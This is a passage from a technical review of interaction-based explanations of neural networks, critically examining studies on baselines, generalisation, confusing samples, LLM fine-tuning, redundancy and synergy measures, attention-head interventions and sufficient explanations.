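This formula gives a very lopsided U-shaped curve. For ten variables, F falls to about 6% of its starting value at m = 5 and recovers to only 11% at m = 8. In general, the right end is 1/(n − 1) as high as the left. To compare the theory with real networks, the researchers replaced n with a much smaller effective number of variables, arguing that networks learn redundant features. That may be reasonable, but it gives the theory an adjustable number, so a close fit is less impressive.

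A more basic problem is that the measure produces a U-shaped curve even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose all 1,024 outputs for ten variables are independent random numbers. The curve still dips in the middle, because the value there is an average over 70 contexts and is typically 12% as large as the single value at either end. To attribute the dip to learning, researchers would have to show that it is deeper than the same network's dip before training.

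The average can also be low when interactions are strong, if positive and negative effects in different contexts cancel, as they did in the majority vote of three. Averaging the absolute differences within each order would distinguish this case from a network in which the pair has no joint effect.

The spindle and the U are compatible, even though one peaks at medium orders and the other is lowest there. A table of random outputs has both shapes, because the spindle shows the sum of effects over many groups, while the U shows the average of effects over many contexts.

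### Training networks to favour one kind of context

The interventions are more informative than the curve. Deng and colleagues add a term to the training loss based on the quantity

Δu = average of [v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) v(S₁)],

where S₁ is a random part of S₂, and the two sets contain fractions r₁ and r₂ of all the variables. In a purely additive network whose baseline output is 0, keeping 70% of the variables gives 70% of the full output on average, so Δu is 0 and only interactions can change it. The added term either trains the network to classify from Δu or makes classification from Δu as uncertain as possible.

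For the "low-order" networks, the researchers suppressed Δu with r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 1. In a long input, this Δu weights a dividend of k variables by about 1 − 0.7^(k − 1), or 0.3 for a pair and 0.76 for a group of five. The penalty therefore discourages large groups more than small ones, which connects the experiment to the other meaning of order. For the "high-order" networks, they used r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 0.5. The printed formula divides by zero at these values, so the actual calculation must have differed slightly.

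The table gives the training loss, followed by the gap between test and training loss.

| Network type | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-order | 0.093 / 0.384 | 0.059 / 0.396 | 0.188 / 1.66 | 0.226 / 1.75 |
| Normal | 0.004 / 0.580 | 0.002 / 0.507 | 0.016 / 2.76 | 0.006 / 2.98 |
| High-order | 0.004 / 0.761 | 0.002 / 0.614 | 0.027 / 2.88 | 0.011 / 3.35 |

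The low-order networks fitted their training data less closely, but they had the smallest gap in every column and the lowest test loss, which is the training loss plus the gap. On tabular data, the different types of network ended with similar test accuracy, so a lower loss may partly mean that a network is less confident when it is wrong.

The type of penalty alone can't explain these results, because the low-order and high-order networks both had a term that made some of their predictions uncertain, yet their gaps moved in opposite directions. This is the best evidence in this line of work that the kind of interaction a network learns affects how well it generalises.

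The differences were larger under adversarial attack, where an attacker makes small changes to an input to cause an error. On census data, an eight-layer low-order network was right 44.65% of the time, a normal one 39.33% and a high-order one 2.02%. But the high-order networks were better at using the overall layout of an image. They were much more accurate when masks covered only the edges than when the same amount of masking was scattered across the image, while low-order networks did about as well or better with scattered masks.

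### Which interactions carry over to new data?

A more direct way to study generalisation is to compare the interactions in training and test inputs. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, averaged the effect of each interaction over the training inputs and again over the test inputs. They treated positive and negative effects as separate entries and calculated the Jaccard similarity

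Sim = (sum of the smaller values) / (sum of the larger values).

If a pair's average effect is 3 in the training data and 2 in the test data, the similarity for that pair alone is 2/3. If the effect changes sign, the similarity is 0. In three image classifiers and a small BERT model, similarity fell as the order of the interactions rose, consistent with an earlier finding by the same group.

Random variation could produce some of this decline. If the average effects at some order were only independent noise, their similarity would be about 0.17, whatever the network had memorised. Effects of large groups are more sensitive to noise in the outputs, so their similarity would be closer to 0.17. Comparing two random halves of the training set would show how much similarity to expect when neither half is new to the network.

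The formula also identifies an interaction by the positions of its variables in a list. For images, it compares patches at the same location, even if one picture has a wing there and another has only sky. A low similarity can therefore result from differences in what the patches contain, as well as from memorisation by the network.

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* tries to separate the interactions that generalise from those that don't. It hypothesises that the strength of generalisable interactions decays steadily with order, while non-generalisable interactions have a spindle-shaped distribution across orders. The measured distributions had the decaying shape just before the gap between training and test loss opened, and the interactions the networks added afterwards had the spindle shape.

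The paper also reports two experiments on trained networks, one that added random noise to the parameters and one that made small adversarial changes to the inputs. The resulting changes in the interactions formed a spindle, which grew with the amount of noise. But almost any diffuse disturbance should produce a spindle, because there are more possible interactions of middle order than of low or high order. The experiments show what noise looks like in this measure, but they do not establish whether overfitting is the same thing as noise.

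To separate the two kinds in a given network, the paper fits the sum of two curves to the measured strengths. One curve, the spindle, is a stretched version of the binomial coefficients C(n, m), with adjustable width and height. The other, a decaying curve, comes from the theory of two-phase learning and has an adjustable noise level and height. These four parameters fit 20 strengths, the positive and negative totals at each of ten orders, with little error. As the researchers injected more noise, the fitted spindle grew and the decaying part stayed about the same.

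This second result is a useful check, since a poor method of separation would have changed both parts. But the method divides total strength without identifying which interactions belong to each part. If a network's pairs have a total strength of 10 and the fit assigns 8 to the decaying curve, the method doesn't show which pairs make up the other 2. The paper acknowledges that some interactions in the decaying part may fail to generalise and some in the spindle may generalise. It also made the comparison with test data by order and did not test the fitted parts separately on new inputs.

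### The same input can be confusing for one network only

Inputs vary widely around these averages. In the overfitting phase, Zhang and colleagues found many high-order interactions in some inputs and hardly any in the rest. The positive and negative effects of these interactions mostly cancelled. They call the inputs with many high-order interactions confusing samples and identify them by the average order of their interactions, weighted by strength. The average order of the three-word phrase is (1 × 4 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 5)/18, or about 2.1, compared with 1 for the additive network g.

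Confusing inputs overlapped considerably with the inputs that had the highest loss, but some high-loss inputs had only a few interactions, and the network classified some confusing inputs with high confidence. Surprisingly, two networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy usually had different sets of confusing inputs.

To find the reason, the researchers copied parts of trained networks into new ones. When two ResNet-56 image classifiers had the same first nine layers, similar sets of test images confused them, even if their later layers started from different values. The sets stayed similar when the two networks trained on separate sets of 1,000 images. Different images confused networks with different early layers, even though they had the same training data. Sharing just the first layer was enough to make the sets similar. A small BERT model showed the same pattern when the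 researchers shared or changed its first block.

The paper concludes that the random starting values of the early layers determine which inputs are confusing. The experiments don't isolate starting values, because the copied layers came from networks that had already been trained. The choice of masks may also make the networks' interactions more alike. For images, the researchers masked patches in an intermediate layer instead of the picture itself, so two networks with identical layers up to that point receive the same masked features.

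Even so, a high average order may indicate a problem with how this network treats an image, while another network might classify the same image using simple interactions. Removing every such image would fit the dataset to accidental features of one network.

### Fine-tuning a language model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model further on examples of the desired answers. Zhang and colleagues used interactions to study why this training sometimes helps large models and sometimes makes them worse. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with three to eight billion parameters on datasets for emotion recognition, legal reasoning and general instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

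The study compared each model's interactions at every checkpoint with those it had before fine-tuning. Within roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many of the cancelling, high-order interactions described earlier. After that, new interactions of the same kind appeared, and as these grew, the gap between training and test loss widened. The study found few reliable new interactions at any stage. It recommends short fine-tuning and suggests using interactions to decide when to stop.

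The definitions may overstate how common new interactions are. An interaction counts as preserved only if it is present at every checkpoint so far, and any other interaction in the current list counts as newly emerged. An interaction that was present before fine-tuning but missing from a single list therefore counts as new in every later list that includes it. If each extraction had a 95% chance of finding a real and unchanged interaction, only 36% of such interactions would still count as preserved after 20 checkpoints. Repeating the extraction on a model that isn't being trained would show how often this happens.

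The reliability test may also wrongly reject new knowledge. It checks whether a second language model shares the interaction, but that model may not have been fine-tuned on the same examples. If the first model learned a correct association between a legal term and a verdict during fine-tuning, the association would then count as unreliable because the second model lacks it.

### Right answers for doubtful reasons

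Whether two models share an interaction is only a proxy for whether it is correct, since both can make the same mistake. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* instead compares interactions with human knowledge of the subject. It found many unreliable interactions behind the accurate outputs of language models that made legal judgments.

Scores for individual words may not be enough to show that a model reached the right legal judgment for the wrong reason. Suppose a case describes one man who threatened the victim and another who struck the blow. A model that predicts the right charge for the second man could give high scores to his name, "threatened" and "struck". These scores might look sensible because all three belong to the case. But an interaction between his name and "threatened" would suggest that the model had attributed the first man's act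 to him.

Such a finding is only as reliable as the list of interactions and the labels. Someone has to decide which facts are legally relevant to which person, and lawyers may disagree. Counting unreliable interactions is also risky when several lists match the outputs equally well. A more convincing test would remove the first man's threat from the text of the case. If the model's confidence in the charge against the second man then falls, the model was using a fact that should have made no difference.

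## What can interaction explanations not show?

Interactions summarise a table of outputs on masked inputs. The table changes with the baseline, leaves out most of the inputs a network could receive, and doesn't include the steps between input and output. Even a complete and exact list of dividends has these limits, and a list of pair scores has more.

### The baseline decides which variables interact

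A function of three bits outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If masking sets a bit to 0, the output for the input (1, 1, 1) is 1 when one or three bits are left unmasked, and 0 when none or two are. Each single bit then has a dividend of 1, each pair has −2, and the triple has 4.

Suppose we instead mask a bit by replacing it with a random bit and averaging the outputs. A single random bit makes odd and even parity equally likely, so every masked version gives 1/2. The triple now has the only nonzero dividend, which is 1/2.

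| Baseline | Single bits | Pairs | Triple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | −2 each | 4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, −1 | 2 for the last two bits, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random bits | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

A bit can have an effect only if its baseline differs from its actual value, so the same function at the same input can have interactions of order three, two, one or none, depending on the baseline. The last row is the average over all eight fixed baselines. Only the all-zero baseline produces a three-way effect, which is 4, so the average three-way effect is 4/8, or 1/2.

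Sparsity also depends on the baseline. Parity of ten words was an extreme exception to sparsity, with 386 large dividends. If masking instead replaced each of the ten bits with a random bit, the same function would have only one dividend, the minimum for any function that isn't constant.

### Masked inputs that never occur

A model of Californian house prices was probably never trained on a house with the latitude of San Francisco and the longitude of San Diego, because that point is in the Nevada desert. Masking longitude can create this input. Two models could therefore predict the same price for every house in California and still have different interactions, because their outputs differ for points in Nevada.

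Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that artificial inputs, made by replacing values in real ones, cause no error because the measured quantity is defined as the network's response to the replacement. This is a fair defence if the goal is to learn how the network responds when a value is wrong or missing. But it doesn't show that the network's response to artificial inputs explains its decision about a real one.

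The alternative is to draw replacement values that fit the variables that are kept. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares the two approaches on random forests by taking replacements either from the whole training set or from similar rows. The rankings of variables agreed fairly well for insurance charges, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.8, but less well for Californian houses, at 0.47 to 0.58. Strongly correlated variables such as latitude and longitude changed the most. Oh recommends reporting both versions for such variables, since replacements from the whole training set show how the model responds to a change, while those from similar rows show effects within the data.

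Aghilar and colleagues propose choosing a baseline based on knowledge of the subject, justifying the choice, comparing several plausible baselines and reporting how much the results differ. When they compared a baseline of random bits with one of values resampled from the data, two of the three parts of their measure changed by about 0.1 on average. This is weak evidence that the choice of baseline matters little, because their parity data already consisted of random bits, which made the two baselines nearly the same there. On a dataset with continuous variables, the changes were almost 0.2.

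Belahcen and Mussard avoid a general-purpose baseline by comparing two specific inputs. In their example, one input is a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history, and the other is the same applicant with both features changed. The mixed inputs change only one feature, so they describe applicants who could plausibly exist. The interaction then explains why the two scores differ, which is a clearer question than why an applicant got a particular score. Usually, though, many different changes would get the loan approved, and each can give a different list of interactions.

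### What does the sign of a pair score mean?

The sign of a pair score does not reliably distinguish synergy, where two variables achieve more together, from redundancy, where they overlap. In the earlier example, "boring and disappointing", the adjectives overlapped, but their interaction was +1.

Aghilar and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They claim to prove that signed pair scores mix unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. Their proof uses the parity of three bits with random replacement. Only the triple has a dividend, which is 1/2 or −1/2 depending on the input. The Shapley interaction index still gives each pair a score of 1/4 or −1/4, which looks like a pairwise effect.

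They also state that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of 0, and so erase the interaction. The pairs score 0 only if one computes these indices up to order three, and then the triple has its own score of ±1/2, so the interaction is not erased. At order two, the triple has no score of its own, so its effect goes to the pairs, and each pair gets a score of magnitude 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor and 1/4 under Faith-Shap.

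The result therefore shows that pair scores can mislead when read without the higher-order interactions. It is not evidence that a full list of interactions lacks the information. Aghilar and colleagues call it an exact failure on one minimal example rather than a universal impossibility.

Their alternative describes each variable with three numbers. Let L(C) be the network's average loss when only the variables in C stay. The gain from adding variable i is

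gain(i, C) = L(C) − L(C with i).

They compute this gain for every context C and define:

- **Uniqueness (U):** the smallest gain in any context.
- **Redundancy (R):** the gain when i is the only variable present, minus U.
- **Synergy (S):** the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when i is the only variable present.

The three numbers add up to the largest gain. In the parity example, each bit has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2, which correctly shows that the bit helps only in combination.

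The names can be misleading, as with the phrase "never fails to impress." If the loss is the negative of the sentiment score, the gain is the rise in the score.

| Word | Gain alone | Gain with one other word | Gain with both | U | R | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never | −1 | 2 or −4 | 4 | −4 | 3 | 5 |
| fails | −1 | 2 or −4 | 4 | −4 | 3 | 5 |
| impress | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

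The redundancy measure counts any drop in a word's effect below its standalone gain, whatever the cause. "Impress" has a redundancy of 3 because "never" changes its effect from 2 to −1, but the two words aren't redundant in the ordinary sense, because they don't supply the same information.

When many gains are estimated with noise, the smallest estimate tends to be too low and the largest too high, so noise can inflate both redundancy and synergy.

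### How well did the alternative measure work?

Aghilar and colleagues first tested the method on networks trained on artificial data with known structure. On a dataset of eight variables, its estimates of uniqueness and of the synergy of pairs correlated strongly with the true roles (0.98 and 0.91). For redundancy, the correlations were only 0.19 for single variables and 0.26 for pairs. The main text reports only the two high correlations, although the method is meant to separate redundancy from synergy.

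The new measure also reportedly recovered up to 411 times as much signal as pair scores on the parity task. The theorem doesn't explain that figure. It gives a pair a synergy of 1/2 and a Shapley interaction score of magnitude 1/4, so the ratio should be about 2. The difference may come from averaging over inputs, which would make positive and negative pair scores cancel.

The next test used 880 chest X-rays with the abnormal area marked. The researchers divided each image into 196 patches and compared the resulting heatmaps with those of other methods. The pointing score below is the share of images where the highest-scoring point fell inside the marked area. For the deletion score, they removed areas from highest-scoring to lowest and tracked the network's output, so a lower number is better.

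| Method | Pointing score | Deletion score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New measure | 0.286 | 0.269 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.268 | 0.332 |
| Gradient | 0.433 | 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.335 | 0.294 |
| Random heatmap | 0.030 | 0.309 |

The paper emphasises the improvement over Grad-CAM on deletion, but Grad-CAM did worse than a random heatmap on that test. The new measure beat Integrated Gradients, a stronger baseline, by a smaller margin. The plain gradient was clearly the best at finding the marked area. Neither score tests whether the method separates redundancy from synergy, because nobody knew the correct answer for these images.

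### Substitution and switching off

Oh gives a more direct example of what a pair score does not show. In this example, each of two conditions is randomly true half the time, and masking a condition means averaging over the cases where it is true and where it is false.

- In an OR rule with both conditions true, the outputs are 1 with both kept, 1 with either kept and 3/4 with neither. The pair score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4.
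- In an AND rule where only the first condition is true, the outputs are 0 with both kept, 1/2 with the first kept, 0 with the second kept and 1/4 with neither. The pair score is 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4.

Either condition could replace the other in the OR rule, while in the AND rule the false condition switches off the effect of the true one. The pair scores are identical, but the full lists of dividends differ because the second condition has an individual effect of +1/4 in the OR rule and −1/4 in the AND rule.

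Oh turns this distinction into labels for individual variables. The method measures a variable's effect alone, its effect when all the other variables are present, and the joint effect of those other variables without it. It then assigns one of six labels:

- **Inactive:** the variable has little effect either alone or in context.
- **Standalone:** its effect is about the same alone and in context.
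- **Amplified:** its effect is larger in context.
- **Reversed:** its effect changes direction in context.
- **Redundant:** its effect is smaller in context, and the other variables reproduce at least half of what it lost.
- **Gated:** its effect is smaller in context, and the other variables don't make up for the loss.

In the three-word phrase, "never" and "fails" each have an effect of −1 alone and 4 in context, so both are labeled reversed. "Impress" has an effect of 2 alone and 1 in context. Without it, the other two words score 1, which accounts for the whole drop, so "impress" is labeled redundant. In the shorter phrase "never impress", its effect goes from 2 alone to −1 in context, and its label changes to reversed.

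On artificial functions with a known rule, the labels correctly identified 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones. Oh reports an accuracy of 0 for interaction values alone, which was inevitable because the rule for converting those values into labels could not distinguish the two. When Oh added the sign of the partner's individual effect, Shapley-based scores identified about 99% of redundant cases and 75% of gated ones. As Oh acknowledges, this information was already in the scores, and the new part is the rule for interpreting it.

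The labels can make a real prediction easier to describe. In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking by itself substantially raised the predicted charges. For smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, the other variables increased that effect by an average of $7,198, and for smokers with a lower index they reduced it by $8,804. A single score for smoking would combine smoking's own effect with the change due to the other variables.

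However, the label doesn't show which feature is the partner, so finding that body-mass index was responsible took a separate calculation. The label also depends on how large an effect must be to count. On fitted models, agreement with the labels for the true function rose from 60–70% to 97% as Oh raised this threshold from 1% to 20% of the output's standard deviation.

The label "redundant" also describes the model rather than the data. When two variables were near-copies, XGBoost often relied on just one, and the other came out as inactive in 72% of cases. This may help explain why Aghilar and colleagues recovered redundancy so poorly. They compared their estimates with the structure of the data, but the trained networks may have used only one of the two redundant variables.

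### Changes smaller than a mask

The two income functions behind Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about small changes to an input show that dividends can't reveal the effect of such changes either, although the theorem itself isn't about interactions. Both functions have a dividend of 2 for income and no other effects, but one rises near the applicant's income and the other falls. Listing interactions doesn't distinguish them, because only one variable is active and there are no interactions to add to the attribution score.

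The direction of an interaction can also differ near the input. Compare

- 3ab
- 3ab − 6a(1 − a)b(1 − b).

The extra term is 0 whenever a or b equals 0 or 1, so the pair has a dividend of 3 in both functions. If we instead measure the interaction as both variables fall from 1 to 0.9, it is 3 − 2.7 − 2.7 + 2.43 = 0.03 in the first function. In the second, the output with both variables at 0.9 is about 2.381, so the interaction is about −0.019. The variables reinforce each other over the full range in both functions, but they work against each other near the input in the second.

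Belahcen and Mussard's surface would show this difference because it includes partly unmasked inputs. But it covers only the region between the baseline and the input. If the baseline income is zero, the surface doesn't show what would happen after a raise.

In text, a small change usually means replacing one word with another. The eight outputs for "never fails to impress" don't include the outputs for "rarely fails to impress" or "never fails to annoy", so the network could respond to either phrase in any way and the interactions would stay the same. Finding out how it responds requires running the network once on each new phrase.

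### What happens inside the network

Interactions can't show how a network computes its output, so the two small ReLU networks for the three-word phrase had identical interactions even though one had a unit for each combination of words and the other was a lookup table.

We can tell the two networks apart by changing one unit. Both have a unit that equals 1 for "never fails" when "impress" is masked. If we set this unit to 0 and run the full phrase, the first network's output falls from 2 to −1, because the unit would otherwise be active. The second network's output stays at 2, because the unit was already 0 for the full phrase.

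Aghilar and colleagues intervened in this way on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appeared only once. Earlier research had identified attention heads involved in this task and assigned them roles. For example, "name-mover" heads copy a name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads help the model avoid the repeated name.

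The researchers treated ten of these heads as the variables. To mask a head, they replaced its output with its average on other sentences. They ran all 1,024 combinations of masked and active heads and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct name. One name-mover head lowered this preference by 0.24 when it was the only one of the ten left active, but raised it by 0.78 in the most favourable combination.

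The paper concludes that testing heads one at a time misses this kind of contribution. However, its test restores one head while the other nine stay masked, whereas many studies remove one head from an otherwise intact model. For "never" in the phrase, restoring the word alone gives −1, while removing it from the full phrase gives 4. Similarly, a name-mover head that depends on S-inhibition heads could look unimportant when restored alone but important when removed.

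The results also changed with the choice of heads. The paper describes heads with the same role as mostly redundant, but among the ten heads, pairs of S-inhibition heads had an average synergy of 0.20 and a redundancy of 0.04. When the researchers allowed 26 heads to vary, the same four S-inhibition heads had a synergy of 0.15 and a redundancy of 0.16.

These interventions show which heads the output depends on and whether one head's effect depends on another. They don't examine the calculation inside each head, so they can't distinguish two heads that produce the same output in different ways. They also require a baseline, and using a head's average output may put the network in a state it never normally enters. To find out what a head computes, researchers have to examine what it receives and passes on, predict what a particular change should do, and then make that change to test the prediction.

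### Can people use the list?

A full explanation of a ten-word input has 1,023 terms. Limiting it to single words and pairs reduces that to 55, but a twenty-word input still has 210. To find out what happens when one word is removed, a reader has to add up every term that contains it. For a ten-word input, that means adding 10 terms under this limit, or 512 from the full list. Few people would do this by hand, and someone with access to the network can get the answer by running it once more without the word.

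A short list can also mislead, since a reader could easily take the +5 for "never fails to impress" as the score of the phrase. Oh's labels avoid this arithmetic by giving each variable one word, but they don't show which variables belong together.

An explanation in any of these formats can be accurate without helping people. Kang et al. and Butler et al. compared interactions with single-variable scores by how well each predicted a model's outputs. A person might still predict those outputs better from three simple scores than from seven correct interactions. Oh ran no user study, but suggests testing whether people given labels anticipate a model's behaviour and answer "what if" questions better than people given only attribution scores. Such a study should also include a group that can change the input and run the model again, because that is the easiest alternative.

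### Explanations with a guarantee

Another approach is to look for a sufficient explanation instead of scoring variables. A sufficient explanation is a set of variables that, if they keep their values, guarantees the same predicted class however the others change within a chosen range. The smallest such set is usually the most useful.

Suppose each word in "never fails to impress" can be present or absent. The smallest sufficient explanation is "never" and "fails". With both present, the score is 1 without "impress" and 2 with it, so the prediction is positive either way. "Impress" alone isn't sufficient, because adding "never" lowers the score to −2. The explanation leaves out the only word that is positive by itself. It is correct, but it describes something different from what attribution scores and interactions describe.

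In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study how hard it is to find the smallest such set. They use neural additive models, which add up the outputs of several small networks. In the basic version, each small network takes only one variable as input. An algorithm can then calculate how much each variable could lower the score in the worst case and let the variables vary one by one, starting with those that could lower it least. If the score is 2 above the decision boundary and four variables could lower it by 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6, the first three can vary together because they lower it by at most 1.7, and the explanation needs only the fourth.

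This procedure fails when variables interact, because the harm from releasing one variable depends on which others are free. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes as hard as it is for general neural networks, even if each small network takes at most a fixed number of variables as input. In the worst case, finding the smallest set takes exponentially many checks, and each check is a hard problem.

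They offer two ways around this. The first is a stricter requirement that lets a variable take a different value in each small network that uses it, so the computer can analyse the networks separately. Any set that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but the requirement can reject good explanations. If a separate network computed each term of the phrase's formula, "impress" could be absent from the positive terms and present in the negative ones. With "never" and "fails" fixed, the worst case would be 1 − 3 − 3 = −5, so the explanation would need all three words.

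The second way requires the interactions to be sparse. The method merges small networks that share variables until no two blocks share a variable, then analyses each block as a whole. The three-word phrase becomes a single block, and the method again finds "never" and "fails". This gives the smallest ordinary explanation, but it is practical only when the blocks are small.

Refaeli and colleagues compared both methods with greedy searches on nine tabular datasets with interactions between pairs of variables. A greedy search starts with all the variables and releases them one by one if the prediction remains guaranteed. The sparse method found the smallest explanations on all nine datasets. On German credit data, its explanations contained 31% of the variables on average, compared with 55% for the better greedy search. The method with the stricter requirement gave the smallest explanations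 on only four datasets, though it was faster on eight. Some greedy searches averaged almost exactly an hour, so a time limit may have stopped them early and made their explanations larger.

Unlike a list of dividends, a sufficient explanation covers every change within the chosen range, including small ones, but its meaning depends on that range. On breast cancer data, the sparse method's explanations contained 1.6% of the variables on average, or about half a variable out of 30, so the explanation was empty for at least half of the patients. For these patients, no change within the range could alter the prediction, which is useful to know but doesn't identify what the prediction was based on.

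The guarantee also requires a model built from small networks. On bike-rental data, allowing interactions among four variables instead of two raised the model's test accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930, but made the method much harder to run to completion. An ordinary language model isn't divided into small networks, so these algorithms can't provide the same guarantee for it.
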